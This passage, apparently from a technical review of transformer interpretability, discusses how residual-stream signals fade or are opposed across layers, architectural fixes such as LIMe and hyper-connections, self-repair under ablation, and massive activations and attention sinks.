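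When a layer's contribution has a negative cosine with the stream, the stream can change more than its norm indicates. For example, a contribution 30 percent as long as the stream with a cosine of −0.15 leaves the norm exactly the same, even though the layer has replaced some old content with new content.

The positive cosines in the second half are the literal strengthening mentioned in the section on amplification, but we can't tell from them which signals grow. For example, a stream might have two components at right angles, of sizes 90 and 10. If a layer enlarges both by a tenth, its update has a cosine of 1 with the stream and their shares stay the same. If it enlarges only the larger one by a tenth, the cosine is almost the same, at 0.99, but the smaller component's share of the stream's length falls from 11 to 10 percent.

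### Strengthening without much influence

Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time, leaving the stream unchanged at that point, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Later contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but only a little when it was in the second half. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for the model's output probabilities.

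In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, apart from some layers at the very top. Also from about the middle of the model, the logit lens's top five tokens quickly came to match the final ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token.

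Late layers that work in parallel can strengthen existing content while barely affecting one another. Suppose 20 late layers each add 1 to the logit of "Paris", regardless of what the others add. Skipping one lowers their total contribution from 20 to 19 but doesn't change what the other 19 write.

Normalisation contributes to this because it removes the part of a contribution that points along the stream, so later sublayers can't respond to that part. The final normalisation removes it too, so it doesn't directly help the prediction either. The useful part of a late layer's contribution must therefore lie along other directions, which affect the unembedding's output but have little effect on the remaining layers.

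Some of the drop in influence comes from size, though. Skipping a contribution that is 30 percent as long as the stream disturbs the next layers more than skipping one that is 10 percent as long, even if those layers are equally sensitive to both. The researchers didn't divide the effect by the size of what they removed, so their result shows that late contributions have little total influence on later layers, but not that later layers respond weakly to them relative to their size.

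Another experiment replaced the whole stream at one token, after a given layer, with an average taken over other tokens and problems. On a simple arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model but mattered very little after that. This suggests that an early signal might become a smaller share of the stream in the second half with little effect on the answer, because attention has already copied what later positions need.

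### How far the Llama results carry

Most of these figures come from 10 GSM8K problems, so they may not describe how the model handles ordinary prose. For the skipping tests, Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all tokens and problems instead of the average, because a model might use some late layers only rarely. Even the largest effects of late layers were small, which strengthens the evidence that their influence is weak. The maximum is less convincing as evidence that early layers have a strong influence, because a single unusual token could be responsible.

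The cosines are harder to interpret. Models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions overlap. A layer can then produce a negative cosine by writing a new feature, without erasing anything. If a layer erases one feature and writes a new one at right angles to the stream, the cosine reflects only the erasure.

The cosine pattern was similar in every Llama and Qwen model tested, but the sizes of the contributions stayed steadier with depth in the Qwen 3 models than in Llama. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, though its early layers contributed less than its late ones. Those early layers made little use of one another's outputs at earlier tokens. Their outputs accumulated in the stream until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information across tokens, mostly in a single layer. So an early signal can remain usable even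 after the stream has grown for dozens of layers.

Llama shows smaller signs of this too. The researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread to other layers. Most pairs of layers interacted weakly, but a few interacted strongly, including some that were far apart. Some late layers therefore seem to depend on particular early ones. If all signals faded at the same rate and nothing selected among them, influence should decline smoothly with distance.

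Later work partly supports the claim that models underuse their second half. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* examined Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but about the same proportion of their total, and that proportion didn't rise for harder problems or in versions trained to reason at length. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) did find some adaptation to difficulty on a relational reasoning task. It was clearest in models trained with fewer constraints, which reached plausible predictions earlier on easier tasks.

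*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If $L$ layers make independent errors of equal size, the squared error of their average is $1/L$ of a single layer's. We would expect this scaling from layers that work side by side, even if none of them amplifies or suppresses another.

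### Slowing the growth

If fading is harmful, a model that prevents it should work better. Developers have tried several designs, often to keep early signals from losing their share of the stream, a problem they call dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the term to the team behind the Kimi models.

LayerNorm Scaling, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, slows the stream's growth. As described in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, it multiplies the normalised input to layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. Layer 16 gets an input a quarter of the usual length and so tends to write a smaller contribution. Shrinking the later layers' contributions is meant to make those layers more useful. In a shorter stream, what earlier layers add keeps a larger share, so a late layer responds to it more strongly.

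LayerNorm Scaling did not have the intended effect in an independent test. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. One was a standard transformer and another used LayerNorm Scaling. For the other two, MIDAS and LIDAS, the researchers started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle layers during training.

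| Model | Loss on held-out text | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.38 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

LayerNorm Scaling helped on the synthetic tasks but not on the maths problems, and it slightly reduced measured depth use. The model with LayerNorm Scaling concentrated its computation in earlier layers than the standard model did, and it reached its best accuracy sooner. On one of the synthetic tasks, the standard model improved little after layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

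The grown models had the same final architecture as the standard one, including its ordinary residual stream, so that architecture doesn't prevent late layers from doing useful work. How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its architecture. The detailed evidence comes from one model size, although Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern at 360 million parameters.

LayerNorm Scaling did poorly in very deep models too. In tests for *LayerRoPE* (2026), which widens the stream instead of damping it, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models improved up to 256 layers, then got worse at 512.

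Another approach is to normalise the stream itself after each addition, as the original transformer did. This stops the stream from growing, but each normalisation shrinks the old content, so an early signal still becomes a smaller share of the stream. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, kept this arrangement but replaced the plain residual path with one modelled on highway networks, an older design that controls the balance of old and new content. They trained models with more than 1,000 layers, and their design beat pre-normalised models at every depth they compared, from 64 to 1,024.

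### Letting layers choose what to read

Other designs give later layers direct access to earlier states. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Layer-Integrated Memory, or LIMe. Each attention head computes its keys and values from a weighted average of the streams after all earlier layers, while queries and MLP inputs still come from the current stream. Each head's weights are the same for every token in the static version and vary by token in the dynamic version.

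The LIMe experiments used models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 57.7 percent for a standard Llama-style model, 58.3 for static LIMe and 58.4 for dynamic LIMe. The gain is small and uneven, and dynamic LIMe did about two points worse than the standard model on two of the eight benchmarks. Both versions of LIMe also reached a lower training loss than the standard model for the same amount of computation.

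Heads in the middle layers read mainly from the most recent stream, but those in later layers read from older ones. In the static version, layers 11 to 16 favoured the stream after layer 10. In the dynamic version, the final layer gave most weight to layers 2 to 4. Early information was evidently still of some use late in the pass in these models.

The heads' preference for earlier versions of the stream is evidence that signals are lost, but it doesn't distinguish fading from suppression. If a signal's share has shrunk since layer 10 as the stream grew, a head can recover the original share by reading the stream as it was at layer 10. Reading that earlier stream would help just as much if layer 11 had erased the signal.

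Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team, goes further by letting each layer choose among the individual contributions. In the form given in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, c_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(c_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(c_j)\big)}$$

where $c_0$ is the embedding, the other $c_i$ are the earlier layers' contributions, and $q_l$ is a vector that layer $l$ learns. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to one. Each depends on which way a contribution points and not on how long it is, so a layer can't win attention just by writing a larger vector. The contributions keep their original lengths in the sum, however, so a long one still counts for more once it has a given weight.

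If $q_l$ is zero, all the weights are equal, and $a_l$ is the ordinary residual stream divided by $l$. The layer's normalisation then cancels the division, so the standard transformer is a special case of this design. If training makes the weights unequal, equal weights were not the best choice for that model.

Storing each layer's contribution separately takes a lot of memory, so developers often group layers into blocks. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adds up contributions in blocks of four transformer layers, and later layers draw selectively on the block totals. Contributions within a block can still dilute or cancel one another.

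### Several streams in place of one

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Before each layer, the model mixes the streams into one input. Afterwards it mixes the streams with one another and adds the layer's output to each in a learned proportion. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) multiplied together the matrices that mix the streams with one another in a 27-billion-parameter model. In the worst case, the product amplified signals about 3,000-fold. The model's training loss also jumped suddenly at around step 12,000.

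Their remedy is to require that each mixing matrix has no negative entries and that its rows and columns each sum to one. With two streams, for example, such a matrix could be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mixing preserves a signal's total size, so a signal of size 10 in the first stream becomes, for example, 8 in the first and 2 in the second. This constraint reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6. The constrained model's final training loss was 0.021 lower than a standard model's, and its score on GSM8K rose from 46.7 to 53.8 percent. Training took 6.7 percent longer.

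Xie and colleagues also forbid negative weights where a layer reads from the streams and writes to them, so that signals don't cancel there. A layer can still oppose earlier signals, though, because its output can point against what is in the streams.

The original hyper-connections improved results in one study but not in another. In the DeepSeek experiments, they raised the GSM8K score to 53.2 percent even without the constraint. In the much smaller models that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, average accuracy with hyper-connections was 57.6 percent, no better than the standard model's. The studies differ in model size, training data and benchmarks, so the discrepancy has no single obvious cause.

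### Whether a gain means that standard models can't select

Despite these gains, a standard transformer can still pick out an early signal after the stream has grown, as long as the signal has a direction of its own. If the stream vector becomes eight times longer, a neuron can receive the same input from the signal as before if its weights along that direction are eight times larger. The growth is fairly predictable at each depth, so training can build this correction into the weights. Middle-layer MLPs respond strongly to J-lens vectors, which shows that a signal can have a large effect even when it makes up a small share of the stream.

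Larger weights don't reduce interference, because they also amplify any later contributions that overlap with the signal's direction. Fading is therefore harmful mainly where the stream fills with overlapping content. A signal in a direction that few other layers use could lose most of its share of the stream without becoming harder to read. This may also be part of why widening the stream helps.

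A standard model cannot, however, select a signal by the layer that wrote it. If layers 3 and 20 both write along the "France" direction, the stream holds only the sum, and later layers cannot separate the two contributions. LIMe can read the stream as it was before layer 20 wrote to it, and the full version of Attention Residuals keeps the two contributions separate. A gain from either design is evidence that selecting by layer is useful, but it provides little evidence about how well standard models select by direction.

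The two versions of LIMe also suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on context. Static LIMe, which gives each head one fixed mixture of layers for all texts, scored within 0.1 points of the dynamic version. A fixed mixture corrects for how the stream develops in general, so it would help if early signals faded uniformly. If the main problem were that standard models couldn't choose different signals in different contexts, the dynamic version should have had a clearer lead. This is only weak evidence, because the models were small and the differences slight.

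Better training could also account for part of the gains. A direct path between an early layer and a late one carries the training signal back to the early layer, making that layer easier to train. Chen and Wei attribute the failure of older post-normalised models to this training signal vanishing as it travels back through the layers. A design that fixes this problem would improve a model even if no early signal in the finished model had become too weak to use.

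## Does the opposition exist before anything is removed?

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later components often make up for some of the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small did for the name movers. This self-repair could happen because the later components become active in response to the ablation, in which case the intact model need not contain any opposition. It could also happen because they already oppose the ablated component in the intact model and stop once it is gone. Only the second explanation would be evidence that later layers suppress strong signals in normal use.

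### Two mechanisms with the same result

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model to separate the two. An earlier component writes $x$, which in the intact model equals some input $u$. A later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. The two candidates for $f$ are

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(switching on)}$$

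If an experimenter deletes the earlier component by setting $x$ to 0, the output doesn't change in either case. It stays at 0 under erasure and at $u$ under switching on. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to look at what the later component writes in the intact model, which is $-u$ under erasure and nothing under switching on.

Real components can be harder to classify. Suppose a later component writes $f = 0.3u - 0.5x$, where the $0.3u$ comes from a signal that reaches it by another route. It writes $-0.2u$ in the intact model, where $x = u$, and $+0.3u$ after the deletion, where $x = 0$. Its output changes from opposing $u$ to adding to it, even though its response to $x$ is the same in both cases.

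### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance to the model's top token in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output itself adds to that token's logit, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

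For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also deprive later layers of input they need. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Many later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

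At the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Attention contributed more after ablations in early layers, and by layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

The MLPs' opposition was visible in the intact model, so their part of the recovery seems to come from no longer erasing the ablated layer's output. Attention layer 20's response is ambiguous, because it could have switched on after the ablation or the ablated layer could have been suppressing it. McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. This is consistent with a fixed gain, but also with a component that switches on and supplies the missing $u$, since it would supply more on prompts where $u$ is larger. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the earlier signal while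 keeping the prompt the same.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair in GPT-2 Small depends on dropout. DeepMind trained the model in this study without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour models with replacements, but they didn't test this.

### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

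Removing an entire layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

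Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. The correct token's logit was sometimes higher after the ablation than before. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism and doesn't follow simple rules.

Some of it requires no response from any later head or MLP. If $S$ is the final normalisation's divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, and no later component changes its output, the logit changes by

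$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the final stream by about 2 percent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The model has recovered more than half of the loss just because normalisation divides everything by a slightly smaller number.

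Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, because a head that favours the correct token tends to write in the same direction as other components. The researchers tested this on one head in Pythia-160M by replacing its output on the tokens where it mattered most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens when they substituted outputs from other text, and on all of them when they substituted zeros. They estimate that normalisation restores about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

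Rushing and Nanda also found opposition that weakened after an ablation. They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at the MLP neuron that repaired the most on each token. In most cases that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole usually raised the same logit, so measuring whole layers would have hidden this opposition. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect on over 40 percent of the tokens tested. But the neurons differed between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16 percent of tokens.

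Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation for the backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same task, such as copying a name. The first head to detect that the task is needed does it and signals that it is finished. If an experimenter removes that head, there is no such signal, so a later head does the task. As evidence, they added three times a GPT-2 Medium head's own output to its input, and the head's direct effect fell. For other heads the direct effect rose, and heads that detect repeated text didn't seem to be repaired at all.

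This explanation is partly compatible with standing opposition. If a "finished" signal keeps the backup head's activity low, then the earlier head is already suppressing the backup head in the intact model. It is unclear whether the backup head responds in proportion to the signal or only once the signal falls below some level.

### Ablation as a dose

In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether the opposition exists before anything is removed by varying the strength of the earlier signal. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a gain that exists before any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues ran this kind of scaling test on adjacent layers, and the preprint extends it to individual neurons and heads.

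The researchers used four instruction-tuned models from different families (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The researchers kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 per model. They then measured the margin by which the logits for the right answer exceeded those for the wrong one.

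In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried much of the answer. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent. Ahmad and colleagues then made this swap in steps. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, a dose of $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

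A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 swaps its values for the two statements. At 0, the neuron has the same value for both, so it carries no information about which one is true.

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove. If the two activations were 6 and 5, the dose on the true statement would be −11. Replacing the activation with its average works better overall, but doses on individual pairs still reached 5.1 in either direction.

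### A straight-line response

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the researchers replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin fell. They applied the same dose to the core on both statements. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. At a dose of +1 the core is intact, so a negative contribution at that dose shows opposition that exists before anyone disturbs the core.

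They propose that the contribution follows a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and $\gamma$ is its gain on the core's signal. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay. A unit that switched on only when the signal was nearly gone would give a flat line followed by a bend.

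Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that receive the core's output, mostly MLP neurons, plus some single directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. They fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The gain differed reliably from zero in 68 units, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The paper describes these 68 as following the law, but the test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the relationship is linear. For two of the weakest units, a single line through both kinds of statement explains less than 10 percent of the variance.

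After fixing the lines, the researchers tested them on new doses of +½ and −½. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 for Mistral, 0.80 for Gemma, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama. The typical error was 9 percent of a unit's range of response. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the results show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. A slightly curved line predicted the new points with about one sixth of the squared error, although adding the curve changed the gains by less than 3 percent.

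### One neuron in Gemma

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma (L38.n7088) mainly raises the logits of words like "wrong". The table adds its contributions on true and false statements and compares them with the line fitted between +1 and −1.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| −1 (full swap) | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| −3 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| −5 | +3.8 | +6.8 |
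| −7 | +3.9 | +9.7 |

In the intact model, the neuron opposes the right answer by 2.1, a substantial amount given that the whole model's margin, added up the same way, is 9.5. After a full swap, the neuron supports the right answer and supplies 31 percent of the remaining margin on true statements and 22 percent on false ones.

The neuron pushes against the core both before and after the swap. After the swap, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so the same opposition now helps the right one and looks like compensation. At a dose of 0, the fitted line puts the neuron's contribution at −0.4. Removing the core's information therefore removes about three quarters of the neuron's opposition, but the neuron helps the right answer only when the core carries some of the opposite signal.

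The paper's headline figure for this neuron is the change from −2.1 to +3.9, but most of the rise above +1.1 comes from activations more extreme than the neuron normally has. The response also levels off at those activations, well below the line. The evidence for a fixed gain is the smaller change from −2.1 to +1.1.

The Mistral unit L24.n4907 looks dormant in the intact model because two opposing contributions nearly cancel. On its fitted line, other routes contribute +0.095 and the core's signal contributes −0.093. When the core's information is removed, the +0.095 remains, so someone who had only deleted the core would probably mistake the unit for a backup that switched on.

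Opposition can also exist without being directed at the core. Mistral's L31.n13669 opposes the right answer by about 2 on each kind of statement, but only 10 percent of that opposition comes from the core. Among the 47 units with an estimate of this share, the median was 39 percent.

### What the weights predict

If these gains are a permanent feature of the model, the weights should contain some trace of them. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the direction in which each core neuron writes aligns with the directions that each later unit reads, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with better alignment had larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

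The alignment doesn't predict whether the gain is positive or negative, and it correlates about as well with a unit's contribution in the intact model as with its gain. The result therefore supports a real connection between the core and these units, but this method can't determine from the weights alone whether that connection amplifies or suppresses the signal.

The same response appears in the base models, before any instruction tuning. The researchers also replaced the swap with a learned perturbation of many layers, and then combined the two. Of the 31 units they compared, 15 came to support the right answer on both true and false statements under all three interventions. This is decent evidence that the swap didn't create the effect, but it doesn't show that every unit responds the same way to every kind of disturbance.

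### The name-copying heads again

The researchers had compiled the list of true/false units themselves, so they repeated the test on the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names in each sentence. Ten of the published heads are in later layers and can receive the core's output. Seven of these followed the law, and this time the researchers required a roughly linear response as well as a reliable slope.

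All seven heads (five backup heads, the remaining name mover, and the copy-suppression head 10.7) had negative gains. Head 10.7's gain of −0.89 is more than twice that of the other six combined, so much of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw could come from weaker copy suppression. Adding up gains is only a rough guide, though, because some of these heads also affect one another.

The backup heads had small negative gains, from −0.02 to −0.13. Despite its negative gain, a backup head may well support the right name in the intact model, only less than it would if the name movers were absent. In that sense the name movers suppress the backup heads, as the iterative inference hypothesis also predicts.

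Two of the three other heads barely responded. The third, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers applied the dose to head 10.7 as well. This suggests that the curve came from 10.7, which passes on part of the core's signal. A curved response therefore need not mean that the component itself has a threshold.

### How much self-repair the gains explain

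In these experiments, several of the strongest compensating components already push against the right answer in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda had both seen opposition of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues add partial reductions of the core's signal, which show that the opposition shrinks gradually as the signal weakens. These results make it hard to argue that self-repair consists mainly of inactive components becoming active after damage.

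Ahmad and colleagues' claim that this is the single explanation goes further than the evidence, because normalisation is a second cause, at least for deletions. They calculate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the change in three of their most responsive neurons, but those neurons were responding to swaps, which don't shorten the stream the way deletions do. They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't carry over to deletions, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30 percent.

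Uncontrolled doses probably explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. In a balanced true/false test, a substitute activation from another prompt is about as likely to leave the signal unchanged as to reverse it. But ordinary text usually has no partner statement to define a dose, and none of these three papers repeats the Pile experiment with controlled doses. Fixed gains on one task also don't explain why different neurons repair the signal on different prompts.

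The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays also doesn't generalise to later layers as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The strength of the counterweights varies between models too. The strongest in Llama opposes the answer by only 0.10, about 1 percent of the model's margin, while the strongest in Qwen opposes it by 5.7, about 31 percent.

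Averaging could also hide some neurons switching on, because each point on a fitted line averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a neuron had a sharp threshold on every pair, but the thresholds were spread evenly across doses from +1 to −1, its average response would still be a straight line. Responses on individual pairs would reveal the thresholds, but the published fits show only averages.

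One result suggests that the gains don't simply add. If a model has two core neurons and the gains are fixed and independent, the response to swapping both together should equal the sum of the responses to swapping each separately. In Mistral, the joint swap produced more than that sum at low doses, so how some units respond to one core neuron seems to depend on the state of the other. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no gain in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

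## Does a signal's strength decide how it is treated?

The gains that Ahmad and colleagues measured stay roughly constant over a neuron's normal range, so a counterweight opposes the same fraction of a strong signal as of a weak one. In that case, how later layers treat a signal depends on its direction, not its strength. A separate claim is that later layers treat strong and weak signals along the same direction differently, for example by responding only above a threshold. Comparing different directions at equal size tests the first claim, and comparing different sizes along one direction tests the second. The two are easy to confuse because the largest signals in a model also lie along unusual directions.

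### The largest values in the stream

A few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call them massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They exceed 15,000 in Llama 2 70B, and in Gemma 3 they can pass 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

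Massive activations are also very rare. A short sentence in Llama 2 7B produces about 40,000 numbers per layer, of which at most four are massive. These always occur in the same two of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral 7B an ordinary first word doesn't always produce them, though the special marker that opens a text does.

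Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the largest signals in the residual stream from layer to layer. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes these signals. The middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the signals stay almost constant until the MLP in layer 31 writes roughly their negative. The other Llama and Qwen models they studied follow the same pattern, with one or two early sublayers adding the large values and one or a few late ones removing them. The middle layers therefore preserve these signals without amplifying or opposing them.

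Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B to test what they do. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent, but setting them to their averages over 100 texts didn't change accuracy. The model depends on these values, but it uses them as constants, which carry almost no information about the particular text. We therefore can't infer much from them about how later layers treat a strong signal that does vary, such as one for the text's language. A signal's size is also a poor guide to its influence, since J-lens content makes up a small share of the stream but strongly affects the output.

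The cancellation near the end needn't be a response to strength either. The largest value in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so a late MLP could remove most of it by adding the same opposing value every time.

### How an ordinary value becomes a massive one

The MLP that creates massive activations responds to a signal's strength. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input. If one coordinate of the input dominates both projections and the gate is open, doubling that coordinate doubles both and quadruples their product. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the MLP as a quadratic amplifier that works only for inputs along a particular direction.

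In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate can trigger this amplification. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894 of the input to the second layer's MLP. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. The MLP's output contained values of around 400.

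They then gave the MLP random inputs and moved the largest value into different coordinates. A large value in coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but an equally large value in coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not. When they drew inputs with larger extremes, the biggest output along the triggering direction rose from about 40 to about 400. So the MLP amplifies a signal only if it has the right direction, by an amount that depends on its size. They found a triggering coordinate in each of six models from four families, although the coordinate differs between models and in some the trigger is a large negative value.

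But in real text, a single coordinate doesn't seem to fully determine how much attention a token receives. Mao and colleagues changed only coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89 percent for every value from −2.5 upwards and dropped to about 46 percent at −7.5 and below. In the earlier example, the ordinary tokens, which had no massive activations, had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in this coordinate. A first token with a value in that range still received about 89 percent of the attention, so other parts of its vector probably help to distinguish it from ordinary tokens.

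### Attention sinks and gated attention

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token whose vector hardly varies lets the head add almost nothing of consequence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that heads with sinks otherwise attend mainly to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink helps these heads ignore distant text.

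Massive activations make such a token easy for heads to find because normalisation turns it into nearly the same vector every time. Sun, Chen and colleagues list four massive activations in Llama 2 7B, with sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have almost the same ratio as the last two, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If so, one token's values are more than three times as large as the other's. But RMSNorm, ignoring its learned weights, turns the larger pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the smaller pair into 55.0 and 32.7. Later sublayers can hardly respond to the difference in strength because normalisation almost removes it from their input.

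Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and training settings. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Sublayer outputs also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
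| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The two columns on the right do not rise and fall together, as they would if larger activations simply attracted more attention. The model with the largest activations has few sinks, and normalising the sublayers' outputs removes most of the activations' size but leaves the sinks in place. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the massive coordinates down in already trained GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and concluded that whether they cause the sinks depends on the architecture.

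Gated attention gives each head another way to add nothing. In the version that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found most effective, the model multiplies a head's output $y$ by a gate before adding it to the stream:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(W z)$$

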